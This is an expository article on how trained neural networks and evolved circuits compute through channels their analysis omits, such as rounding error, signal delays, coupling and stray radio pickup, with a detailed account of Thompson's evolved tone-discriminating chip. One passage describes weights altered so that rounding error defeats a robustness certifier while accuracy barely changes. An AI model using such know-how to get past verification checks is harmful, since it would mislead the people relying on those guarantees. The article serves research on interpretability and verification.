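# Learned and evolved systems that compute through channels their analysis leaves out

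## What an analysis of a trained system treats as the computation

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining how it computes. A network is a long sequence of arithmetic steps. An automatic training process sets the constants in those steps, called weights, so no programmer can say in advance which steps serve which purpose. Engineers face the same difficulty with electronic circuits produced by artificial evolution, in which a computer varies candidate designs and keeps those that score best. In both fields, the analyst starts by drawing a computation graph, with the system's parts as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and assumes that the parts influence each other only along these edges. That assumption sometimes fails. Trained and evolved systems have depended on signal delays, stray electrical coupling, rounding error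 and statistics shared between examples, which an analyst would not ordinarily include in the graph.

### Drawing the graph

Most language models are transformers. They alternate attention heads, which move information between word positions, with blocks called MLPs, which transform the information at each position. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses a common convention to represent such a model as a graph. Each MLP is one node, each attention head is four nodes, and an edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output is a direct input to the second. Under this convention, Gemma-2-2b, a model with 2 billion weights, has more than 79,000 edges, and Llama-3.1-8b has more than 1.5 million.

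The analyst makes this choice, since nothing in the network determines it. As Sun points out, the graph could have just an input node, an output node and a single edge standing for the whole function. It could also be a trace of the compiled machine code. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes a similar range for causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the input and earlier variables. A "trivial" causal model has one variable, v₁ = h(U), where U is the input and h is the entire network. A very detailed one has a variable for every neuron, on the order of a billion in total, and functions as simple as a dot product. Using fewer variables makes the functions more complicated.

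Even at a fixed level of detail, more than one graph can reproduce the network equally well. Sun and Toneva note that an analyst can produce another such graph by re-expressing an internal variable in different coordinates or by adding a variable that contributes nothing to the output. Agreement with the network's outputs therefore cannot show that a graph is the right one.

### Ablation, patching and circuits

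Once analysts have a graph, they intervene on its nodes. Suppose a model completes "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Ablation fixes the output of one part, such as an attention head, at a constant or average value. If the model no longer prefers "Mary", the head contributed to that answer. Hardware researchers call the same operation clamping. Activation patching is more specific. The analyst runs the model on a second sentence with other names, takes the head's value from that run and inserts it into the first. If the answer shifts towards the new name, the head carries information about who should receive the drink.

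In this literature, a circuit is a subgraph said to produce a given behaviour, though in work on hardware the word keeps its electronic meaning. Sun describes the search for a circuit as choosing 0 or 1 for every edge, to keep as few edges as possible while the model, with everything else ablated, still performs within a margin ε of its original level. An exact search is intractable, and approximate methods can return different circuits when the margin or the performance measure changes. A circuit also typically explains only 60 to 80 per cent of behavioural variance, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

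### One network, three descriptions

"The network" can mean a mathematical function, a program or a machine. The mathematical function operates on exact numbers. Each layer takes the previous layer's output z, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b and applies a simple nonlinear function φ, giving φ(Wz + b). Explanations usually treat the network as this function.

A computer runs something slightly different from the analysed network, because floating-point arithmetic stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, the relative error of one rounding is at most 2⁻²⁴, about six parts in a hundred million, except for results very close to zero. These errors make the order of operations matter. In that format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because there is no room for the last digit. Adding 1 twice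 therefore changes nothing, while adding 2 once gives 16,777,218. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between the analysed network and the running code the implementation gap. One network file in ONNX, a standard format, corresponds to many programs. The format does not record the order of operations, parallel hardware can vary that order, compilers choose among several algorithms for the same layer, and some runtimes merge layers to save time.

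How much rounding error matters depends on the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier, a tool that guarantees that no small change to an image will alter a network's classification. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found pairs of inputs that violated it, but only at distances between roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the 0.141 to 0.3 of practical interest. At those larger distances, a search around ordinary test images found no violation. Murray then modified the weights of the network that classified handwritten digits, adding terms that cancel in exact arithmetic but amplify rounding error about a million times. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the tool still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these,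 the search now found a nearby image that the running program classified differently. Because the added terms cancel in exact arithmetic, an analysis that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the modified network from the original.

An analyst can also work at a lower level and study the network's code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) extracts a network's implementation as plain C and applies software verifiers to it, but existing tools cannot yet handle the scale of the problem.

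The physical device, with its transistors, heat and supply voltage, is the level below the program. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared 15 healthy machines with 15 that had failed a cloud provider's hardware tests. They used a compiler that fixed the order of instructions, and confirmed that the healthy machines all produced exactly the same results, so any difference on a failing machine came from its hardware. On the worst machine, an average of about 2.9 per cent of the values leaving the attention modules in the forward pass were wrong, and no error was signalled. Three of the 15 failing machines showed no errors in that experiment. The errors came in bursts, and on two machines they peaked in the first steps of training, probably because the system as a whole was busier then. The result of a multiplication could therefore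 depend on what else the machine was doing. The exact agreement among the healthy machines shows how well working digital hardware keeps such physical influences out of a program, a protection that evolved electronics lacks unless someone builds it in.

Analysts also simplify on purpose, and normalisation is the usual example. It rescales a network's activations, meaning its intermediate values, by statistics such as their mean and spread. Layer normalisation computes these statistics within one activation vector, while batch normalisation computes them over a batch of examples, so the result for one example can depend on the others. The vector (2, −2, 1, −1) has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.58, so layer normalisation turns its first entry into 1.26. If the last two entries change to 7 and −7, the first entry becomes 0.39, even though it is still 2 before normalisation.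 Barez and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their equations for the transformer, arguing that for a fixed input it amounts approximately to a single rescaling factor, with the remaining terms absorbed into neighbouring weights. That shortcut is reasonable for one input, but the factor changes across inputs or after an intervention, and any part of the network that writes into the vector can alter how much every other part's contribution counts.

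### When a simple description is correct

Some simplification is unavoidable, so analysts need a standard for when it is legitimate. The main candidate is causal abstraction, a relation between a simple model and a detailed one in which interventions on the two correspond. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

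L is the detailed model and H is the simple one. L_i is the detailed model after an intervention i, and Run gives the values that all variables take when the computation finishes. The map τ translates a state of L into a state of H, and ω translates an intervention on L into one on H. The equation has to hold for every intervention that ω covers, so intervening on L and then translating to H must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on H.

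Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a psychology task in which a participant sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation, matching or non-matching. In the simple model, B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The detailed model is a small network of thirteen variables. Two of its hidden units stand for B₁ and two others for B₂, and τ assigns each of these variables the value 1 when its two units hold equal values. If the first pair matches and the second does not, C is 0. Forcing B₂ to 1 in the simple model changes C to 1. The corresponding intervention on the network, called activation patching, gives the two units for B₂ the values they would take if the second pair of objects matched. The network then finishes its computation, and its translated output must also be 1.

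This is a much stronger requirement than matching outputs, because a wrong account of the intermediate steps can fail it even when every unperturbed answer is right. But both sides of the equation are models. Geiger and colleagues state that a precise claim about a physical object has to begin with a mathematical description of it. If L is the network computed with exact numbers, the equation can always hold even though the program or the device does something L does not contain. Even where L is adequate, the tests researchers derive from the condition have limits.

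### Omitted channels

An omitted channel is a route, missing from the analyst's computation graph, by which one part of a system affects another or the outside world affects the system. To establish that such a channel matters, an investigator has to show that the dependence exists, that the graph omits it, and that the system relies on it, meaning that blocking or altering the channel changes the system's performance.

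Suppose a circuit board carries two parts, A and B, with no wire between them. Both draw power from one 5-volt supply through a shared lead with a resistance of 0.5 ohms. B is a logic gate that treats its input as a 1 when the input exceeds half of B's supply voltage. While A is off, that threshold is 2.5 volts, so an input of 2.49 volts counts as a 0. When A switches on, it draws 0.1 amperes through the shared lead, which lowers B's supply by 0.05 volts to 4.95 volts. The threshold falls to 2.475 volts, so the same input now counts as a 1.

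An experimenter can show that B depends on A by holding B's input at 2.49 volts, switching A on and off, and observing that B's output follows. A diagram that includes only signal wires omits this channel because it has no path from A to B. Adding the supply voltage as a node creates that path, so the new diagram includes the channel even though the board is the same.

To test for reliance, an experimenter blocks the route, for instance by giving B its own lead from the supply, and measures how well the whole board does its job. If B's input in normal use is always close to 0 or 5 volts, the small shift in threshold never changes B's output, and the board works as before. In that case B's threshold does depend on A, but the system does not rely on that dependence. If the board's job is instead to show through B's output whether A is on, with B's input held at 2.49 volts, the board fails when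 B has a separate lead. A careful experimenter would also check that B still works as a gate on its new lead, because a drop in performance could otherwise come from damage to B.

Engineers normally treat this kind of coupling as noise, and place small capacitors beside chips to smooth out brief dips in the supply voltage. Artificial evolution selects only on the score, so it keeps a coupling that raises the score. This happened in a chip evolved to tell two tones apart, where some cells affected the chip's behavior even though they had no wired path to the output.

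Murray's classifiers show why reliance on an omitted channel needs its own test. The ordinary networks round their numbers and the exact-number description leaves this out, but at practical distances the search found no answer that rounding changed. Rounding did change answers in the altered digit classifier, but accuracy stayed nearly the same, which gives no reason to think that the network uses rounding to do its task.

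In interpretability, the usual checks on a circuit can miss an omitted channel. The search for a circuit decides which edges of the graph to keep and which to ablate. It cannot select or deliberately remove a channel that has no edge, so the channel may keep operating while the analyst ablates everything outside the proposed circuit. In the board example, forcing A's output wire to a fixed voltage would not stop A from drawing current. If the channel contributes to the computation, its contribution is wrongly attributed to the circuit. A low recovery score would indicate that something is missing, but a perfect score would not rule out an omitted channel, because the full and reduced systems usually run on the same machine, with the same arithmetic and often the same batch of examples.

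Such a graph can predict every output in the laboratory and still misdescribe how the outputs arise. The error matters when someone uses the explanation to predict behaviour under new conditions. Barez and colleagues list safety guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs among the uses that most need mechanistic analysis. Such a guarantee requires a graph that includes everything the system relies on, because a different batch, number format or machine can change a channel that the graph leaves out.

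## The chip evolved to tell two tones apart

The best-known evolved system with a channel missing from its analysis is an electronic circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved it in the mid-1990s and described it in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He used intrinsic evolution, which means he tested every candidate design on a real chip rather than in a simulation. Some of the circuit's cells influence the output without a wired path to it. Later measurements showed that the circuit also retains information about elapsed time in a form its logic diagram cannot represent.

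### The chip and the task

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip with a memory whose bits determine its circuit, so a computer can change the circuit by writing new bits. Thompson's FPGA, the Xilinx XC6216, has 64 × 64 cells. Each cell exchanges signals with its neighbours to the north, south, east and west, and contains a function unit that computes a logical function of their signals, such as AND or OR. The function unit can also act as a multiplexer, which uses one signal to select which of two others to pass on. In each direction, the cell sends out either its function unit's result or a signal that arrived from another side, so it can carry a neighbour's signal straight across while computing something unrelated.

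Thompson restricted evolution to a 10 × 10 corner of the array. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits specified a complete design. The cells outside the corner produced constant values, and the single input and single output stayed in fixed positions. Connections inside this chip run in only one direction, so no string of bits can join two outputs and damage it. The evolutionary program could therefore try any string without checking it first.

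The input was a square wave, a voltage that alternates between low and high. The output had to settle at 5 volts for one of the two frequencies and at 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock could easily tell them apart by counting the ticks between one rise of the wave and the next, but Thompson provided no clock or external timing components. A signal crosses one cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, so even a path through all 100 cells would delay it by less than 500 nanoseconds, while the high half of each cycle lasts about 50,000 nanoseconds at 10 kHz and 500,000 at 1 kHz. A circuit can build its own clock from a ring oscillator, a loop of cells whose output keeps flipping. *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997) reports that Thompson thought a clock built this way would take far more than 100 cells.

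### How the program scored and bred designs

The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five at each frequency, in random order. During each burst an analogue integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, measured the circuit's output. Thompson calculated the score as

fitness = (1/10) | k₁ Σ_{t∈S₁} i_t − k₂ Σ_{t∈S₁₀} i_t |

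where i_t is the integrator's reading at the end of burst t, S₁ is the set of 1 kHz bursts and S₁₀ is the set of 10 kHz bursts. The constants are k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. Since each set has five members, the score is half the difference between the average readings for the two tones, after the constants have rescaled them.

The constants kept evolution from getting stuck on circuits that merely copy their input to their output. The output of such a circuit is high half the time at either frequency, so it should score zero. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two waves. The ratio of the constants implies that its reading was about 0.7 per cent higher for a copied 1 kHz wave. When Thompson set both constants to 1, this difference gave copying circuits a positive score, and evolution could not get past them.

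Scoring by average voltage also rewarded very small improvements. Earlier experiments, in which the program checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had failed. Under the new score, a mutation that moved the average output slightly in a useful direction had an advantage, whatever physical effect caused the change.

To form each new generation, the program copied the best string unchanged and bred 49 others from parents chosen by rank, with the best expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. With a probability of 0.7, it combined two parents' strings by joining the first part of one to the last part of the other. It then flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. Testing one design took five seconds and a generation took about four minutes, so the 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

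### Logic gates without a clock

A logic gate is a small group of transistors with high gain, meaning a small change in input voltage produces a large change in output voltage. For most input voltages, the output goes to its maximum or minimum, which engineers call 1 and 0. Switching between them takes time, and the output passes through every intermediate voltage on the way.

Conventional design prevents both facts from affecting the result. When a path leads from a gate's output back to its own input, the designer lets that loop update only at set moments, usually clock ticks, after every gate has settled. Thompson describes this as part of a wider strategy. Engineers can't design a chip by solving equations for every piece of metal and silicon, so they divide it into parts and restrict how the parts may interact. A wiring diagram of such a chip is a good computation graph because the engineers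 have suppressed most of the influences the diagram leaves out. Thompson's evolutionary program didn't impose these restrictions.

Without a clock, the time a signal takes to travel can change what a circuit computes. Suppose a signal x reaches both inputs of a gate that outputs 1 when its inputs differ, but takes 3 nanoseconds by one route and 5 by the other. Since both inputs carry x, the output should logically always be 0. But each change in x makes the inputs differ for 2 nanoseconds, and the gate begins to produce a pulse. If the gate needs longer than that to respond fully, the pulse rises only part of the way, and a tiny difference in wiring may determine whether the next gate reacts to it. In a feedback loop, the pulse can return and disturb the gate that produced it. Describing the circuit fully then requires tracking voltages that vary continuously over time.

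Current FPGAs show the same behaviour. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) describes networks of logic gates with feedback and no clock on a modern Xilinx chip. Their outputs varied like analogue signals over a few nanoseconds, and the same digital input did not produce exactly the same trace each time.

### From random strings to a working circuit

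The best of the 50 random designs held its output at 5 volts whatever the input, and scored above zero only because of measurement noise. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input, with a rapid ripple on the high part of each wave. According to Thompson, this ripple was too fast for the chip's gates to be switching fully between 0 and 1. The output was wavering slightly below its normal high voltage, so the gates' analogue behaviour was already visible.

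At generation 650 the output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, apart from occasional drops, but still followed the 10 kHz wave. By generation 1,100 it was almost perfectly steady for the 1 kHz tone. By generation 1,400 the waveforms had become highly irregular, but the circuit scored better because its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson remarks that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would look absurd to a digital designer.

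By generation 2,800 the two outputs had swapped, so the circuit produced 0 volts for 1 kHz and 5 volts for 10 kHz. Either arrangement earns the same score because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference. The only remaining errors were fast glitches at 10 kHz. At generation 3,500 the circuit looked perfect but still produced rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the program for about another thousand generations without any visible change and took the best design of generation 5,000 as the final circuit. When the tone changed, its output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no perceptible delay.

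Those clean voltages reveal little about how the circuit worked inside. The score rewarded steady, well-separated outputs, so any high-scoring circuit would look digital at its output pin.

### The search for cells that mattered

Thompson first traced every path of wires and function units that reached the output. He treated every input to a function unit as able to affect its result, even if the unit's logical function ignored that input, because nobody knew exactly how gates would behave in feedback loops without a clock. His diagram therefore included more than a strictly logical one would, but it still contained only about half of the cells and wires.

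He then looked for the largest set of cells that he could clamp at once without harming performance. Each function unit contains a flip-flop, a one-bit memory that evolution had not used. To clamp a cell, a program replaced the function unit's result with the contents of this memory, fixed at 0 or 1. The program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a random value and measured the circuit's fitness. If fitness fell, it released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another.

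This procedure has a weakness when many cells each have a very small influence. Suppose that noise hides any loss of fitness below 0.5 per cent, and that clamping each of six cells lowers fitness by 0.2 per cent. The program would accept all six clamps one after another, and the circuit would end up 1.2 per cent worse. Thompson had this problem with cells in the top-left corner, even though he used longer measurements than those in the evolutionary run. He dealt with it by comparing several runs of the search and by watching the output on an oscilloscope, sometimes for minutes, to catch rare spikes. The final set of cells therefore depends partly on his judgement by eye.

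Only 32 of the 100 cells remained unclamped. Some of these, which Thompson shaded grey in his drawing, had no connected path to the output and did not appear in his traced diagram, but clamping them still made the circuit worse. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner had a small effect, either adding a few unwanted pulses to the output or briefly delaying its response to a change of tone. Clamping the function unit of a grey cell at the bottom right badly damaged performance, although none of the cell's neighbours took that unit's result as an input. Two active connections did pass through the cell.

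This is good evidence that the chip relied on a channel left out of the analysis. Thompson could find the effect because he tested all 100 cells on the physical chip. If he had clamped only the cells in his traced diagram, he would have discarded the grey cells as irrelevant. The same mistake is possible when testing circuits in neural networks.

Clamping could not identify the physical route, however, because stopping a cell from switching can affect neighbouring components in several ways. Thompson thought a very local interaction was likely. He suggested the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, in which changing currents in one conductor induce voltages in another, but did not say which was responsible.

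### Temperature and position on the chip

Thompson also tested the circuit with other frequencies at three temperatures. During evolution, the chip's case had been at about 31.2 °C, give or take 5 degrees. At that temperature, the output stayed at 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. In between, it pulsed, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. The two training tones were well outside the range where it pulsed, so the circuit had a considerable margin for error.

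Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Heating moved the range of uncertain frequencies up, until the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small part of the time. Cooling moved the range down, and the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree span in which the population had evolved.

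A conventional digital circuit usually behaves the same as it warms, until it nears its temperature limit and suddenly fails. In the evolved chip, a physical property of the components set the frequency that divided the two tones. Resistance, capacitance and signal delay all vary with temperature, so temperature is another channel that the analysis leaves out.

The circuit's performance also depended on its location on the chip. Thompson loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The design that had worked best in the original region lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, although its 1,800 bits were unchanged. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect fitness there. After 100 more generations in the new region, evolution had restored perfect performance. When he moved this population back to the original region, the design that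 had worked best in the new region did worse, and a different one worked perfectly.

The diagram of the 100 cells was the same in both regions, so the loss probably came from small physical differences between them. The circuit also performed worse when Thompson loaded it onto a second chip of the same type. But the loss between regions was modest and evolution repaired it quickly, which suggests that much of the design carried over and only some adjustments were specific to the region. Thompson proposed selecting against designs that depend on such differences by scoring each design on several chips under varied conditions.

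### A timer that is inactive while it measures

By 1996 Thompson knew which cells mattered, but had little idea how they told the tones apart. He and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, had explained much of this by 1999.

An evolved circuit need not divide into parts with separate jobs, so some methods for analysing it are closer to neuroscience than to ordinary electronics. An analyst can change the input signals, temperature or supply voltage, replace parts of the circuit, inject signals and measure internal voltages, although a probe may disturb what it measures. Standard electronics theory may explain some parts even when the whole circuit is too complicated. Simulating the circuit, or rebuilding it from other components, can show how far it depends on the original hardware. Power consumption indicates when voltages inside the chip are changing, and a tuned radio receiver can sometimes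 detect the emissions from rapid changes. Related circuits from the evolutionary run can also help, because an ancestor may use the same mechanism in a simpler form, and slightly different designs in the same population may share it.

Thompson and Layzell provisionally assumed that the cells behaved as ordinary logic gates, which let them draw a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C, all containing feedback loops. A high input fixes the output of some gates regardless of their other inputs, much as an AND gate with one input at 0 must output 0. Those gates fix others in turn, and the cascade breaks every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input rising, all the gates in these two parts hold constant values. In this state, a multiplexer in part C selects its own output from about 9 nanoseconds earlier. This loop, which supplies the output of the whole circuit, can oscillate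 briefly but tends to settle at a constant value.

The circuit's output changes only just after the input falls, and it depends on how long the input has been high. A single pulse of about 50 microseconds, as in the 10 kHz tone, sets the output high, while one of about 500 microseconds, as in the 1 kHz tone, sets it low. The circuit determines its output within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The length of the low intervals does not affect the result, and 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side of a pulse is enough.

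The circuit is therefore inactive for more than 99.9 per cent of the period it measures. If a short pulse and a long one each arrive while the output is high, every gate in A and B has the same value in both cases twenty nanoseconds after the pulse begins, and C holds the same output once it has settled. The input later falls in the same way. A logic diagram must therefore predict the same result for both pulses, even if it includes the correct delay for every wire. But the real circuit keeps its output high after the short pulse and switches it low after the long one, so something on the chip other than the values in the diagram must differ between the two cases.

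This conclusion depends on the circuit being inactive, so Thompson and Layzell checked for activity in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to an external pin, one at a time, and observed at least one from every loop while the circuit was still working. None changed during a pulse. Very brief glitches might circulate without being visible at the pin, so they used two more cells to build a detector for them. It found none in any loop. No single check is conclusive, because routing a signal out sometimes disrupted the circuit and a detector can miss a weak pulse. But the checks have different weaknesses, and all found no activity.

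Thompson and Layzell then tried to reproduce the behaviour elsewhere. They simulated the circuit with many combinations of delays and stray capacitances, but no simulation could tell the tones apart. They also built it from separate multiplexer chips, imitating how the FPGA forms its gates and the relative delays between them, and this version failed too. Both copies settled at the start of a pulse, as the original does, but neither responded correctly to the pulse's length. A failed copy is weak evidence alone, because it may be wrong in some detail. Together with the measurements, though, these failures suggest that the circuit relies on a property of the FPGA that the copies left out.

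### How the circuit uses delays

Thompson and Layzell also found the first circuit in the evolutionary run that responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, because the mutations between them made changes such as taking an input from a different neighbour in a cell whose function ignored that input. Since the ability to discriminate appeared with these mutations, Thompson's decision to keep ignored inputs when he traced the paths was a sensible precaution.

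Part A of the final circuit works in a similar way. When the input falls, A leaves its fixed state and starts to oscillate, and its pattern over the first 100 nanoseconds depends on the length of the pulse that just ended. Delays on the connections from A allow parts B and C to turn this brief difference into a steady output. When a gate combines two rapidly changing signals, its result depends on which arrives first and by how much, so a delay can determine the result just as the choice of AND or OR can. Once the output is set, the loop in C mostly holds it steady while other parts continue to oscillate.

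Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well enough to reproduce it in simulation. They could also explain the influence of the grey cells, which all lie on or next to the routes of the signals from A. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells therefore probably fine-tune delays to which the circuit is especially sensitive. The bottom-right grey cell fits this account, because two active connections pass through it. The simulation cannot show how a neighbouring cell alters a delay, whether through the power supply, electromagnetic coupling or some other effect.

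The logic diagram therefore left out two things. The first was the exact delay on certain connections, including the influence of nearby cells on it. For B and C, adding delays to the diagram was enough to reproduce the behaviour. The second was whatever stores the length of the pulse, which remained unknown. Thompson and Layzell ruled out circulating activity, including glitches and the slow beat that two close frequencies can produce. They also ruled out metastability, in which a gate hovers for a time between 0 and 1, and the gradual warming of components by their own current. They guessed that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, leaving part A in a slightly different condition when it starts to oscillate, but they could not confirm this.

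Some systems with feedback run normally for a long time and then change their behaviour without any outside cause, and a five-second fitness test would not catch this. Even the incomplete account of Thompson's circuit shows that such a failure is very unlikely there. The high half of every input cycle forces all the gates into a known stable state, so errors can't build up over many cycles.

### What popular accounts changed

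The experiment became famous mainly through magazines and websites, and some details changed in the retelling, such as the number and role of the grey cells. Davidson counts five of them besides the 32 essential cells and reports that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected them. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives the same total of 37 cells and adds that disabling any one of the five destroyed the chip's ability to tell the tones apart. Thompson's own account contradicts this. Clamping one grey cell did severe damage, but clamping those in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a slight delay. Taubes, in *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, includes the grey cells among the 32, which agrees better with the original description of the working part of the circuit.

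Explanations of the grey cells also became more definite as people retold them. Thompson suggested electromagnetic coupling as one possibility in 1996, and his work with Layzell established only that the grey cells probably act by changing delays. Damn Interesting names magnetic flux as the most likely cause. Taubes puts electromagnetic coupling first but also mentions the power supply and the silicon beneath the circuit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by researchers in the field, attributes the effect to electromagnetic coupling and mentions no alternative.

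Davidson also reports Thompson's early theory that the feedback loops made delayed copies of the input, which then interfered with the original signal. The later measurements are strong evidence against this, since no signal was circulating during the pulse. By 1999 the grey cells had been at least partly explained, although several accounts present them as the chip's central mystery. The harder problem was how an inactive circuit could register that 50 or 500 microseconds had passed.

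Retellings also exaggerate the circuit's fragility. Taubes writes that a change of a few degrees would stop Thompson's circuits from working, but this one worked perfectly across a 10-degree range and deteriorated gradually outside it. Davidson's claim that it used less than a tenth of the components a human designer would have needed also calls for caution. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim a significant saving in silicon, but he acknowledged that a sufficiently ingenious designer might prove him wrong, and he built no conventional circuit for comparison.

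Settling how the original circuit measures time would probably require the original type of chip, which the manufacturer has discontinued. Later FPGAs had undocumented configuration formats, which made it difficult to evolve their bits directly. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, provide an open-source platform for reviving such experiments. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a working tone discriminator evolved on a Lattice iCE40, with more than 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches. This result shows that the task is possible on other hardware, but it does not identify the mechanism in Thompson's chip, because a circuit evolved on different silicon may keep time differently.

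## Evolved oscillators that depended on the laboratory around them

A probe could not reach most of the wires inside Thompson's chip, and bringing a signal out to a pin sometimes stopped the evolved circuit from working. Layzell built a board for intrinsic evolution that lets investigators measure its connections directly. The circuits that evolved on it were still hard to explain. One depended on an oscilloscope that was not part of the board, and others apparently scored well by picking up radio signals from the laboratory's computers.

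### The evolvable motherboard

*The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) describes a triangular grid of wires with electronic switches that can join them. Up to six smaller boards plug into the grid and carry components the experimenter chooses, such as transistors. About 1,500 switches allow the components to be connected in every combination, for roughly 10⁴²⁰ possible circuits. A computer sets the switches from a string of bits and can load a new circuit in less than a millisecond.

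The switches are harder to inspect than the wires. Each switch chip contains 128 of them, and a probe can reach only their inputs and outputs. A closed switch has a resistance of about 50 ohms and a little capacitance and inductance. These properties are missing from a diagram that draws it as a plain wire. The resistance mattered in an early experiment, in which Layzell gave the evolutionary program a poor NOT gate, a circuit that should output a high voltage for a low input and a low voltage for a high one. Over about 470 generations the gate's score tripled, mainly because the program connected the transistor to the 0-volt line through every spare path. Together, these parallel paths had a lower resistance than any one of them alone, and the gate needed a low resistance at that point.

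### An oscillator without capacitors

An oscillator produces a voltage that rises and falls at a regular rate. In the usual design, a resistor controls how quickly a capacitor releases its charge, and together they set the frequency. Lower frequencies need larger capacitors, which are difficult to make on a chip, so Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator of a precise frequency without capacitors. Bird and Layzell describe the experiment in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. It used ten transistors and had a target frequency of 25 kHz.

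Loops of logic gates tend to oscillate anyway, but transistors do so only at particular operating voltages, which random wiring almost never produces. Preliminary runs that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation confirmed this. Layzell therefore decided to reward any output amplitude, even if the signal was noise, to give the program something to select at the start. The score was

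fitness = a + k (f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|) if f > 60 Hz, and fitness = a otherwise

where a is the amplitude of the output and f is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies are f_min and f_max. A converter turned frequency into voltage for the computer to read, and k is its constant, set so that 25 kHz gave 3 volts.

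The ratio f_min / f_max gives steadier signals a higher score. A constant 25 kHz adds 3 to the score and a constant 20 kHz adds 2.4, but a signal that averages 25 kHz while varying between 20 and 30 kHz adds only 2. The experimenters set the 60 Hz limit to stop circuits from scoring by picking up mains hum from their surroundings, which is at 50 Hz in Britain.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. These were the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequency. It is unclear how they do it. Measurements on a typical one ruled out a slow beat between two fast oscillations as the explanation. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance Layzell expected in the board failed to oscillate. Bird and Layzell think the switches almost certainly play an important part, but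 they had no access to the switches' internal circuitry.

### The evolved radio

Some high-scoring circuits were not stable oscillators. On an oscilloscope, their outputs were only about 10 to 50 millivolts and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The converter responded to anything above 10 millivolts, and the signals were steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score.

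A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, because the voltage from a weak source drops sharply when much current flows. If an aerial behaved like a source with 10 million ohms in series, an input of 100 million ohms would receive about 91 per cent of its voltage, while an input of 10,000 ohms would receive about 0.1 per cent. The motherboard happened to provide both parts. Its printed copper tracks served as the aerial, and an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms served as the input. An analyst would normally leave open switches out of a graph of the circuit, because they mark points that are not connected, and would therefore have left out the radio's input.

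There is direct evidence for the sensitive input. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when a person's hand came close to the board, stayed high while the person remained there, and fell if the person was earthed. The evidence that the scores depended on radio waves from nearby computers is less direct. In their abstract, Bird and Layzell state as fact that the transistors sensed and used these waves, but where they describe the results they write that it "seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals in the air. Radio reception is a plausible explanation for how a weak, unsteady output scored well, but they do not report switching the computers off, or shielding the board, to see whether the scores dropped.

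### An oscilloscope, a soldering iron and the order of the switches

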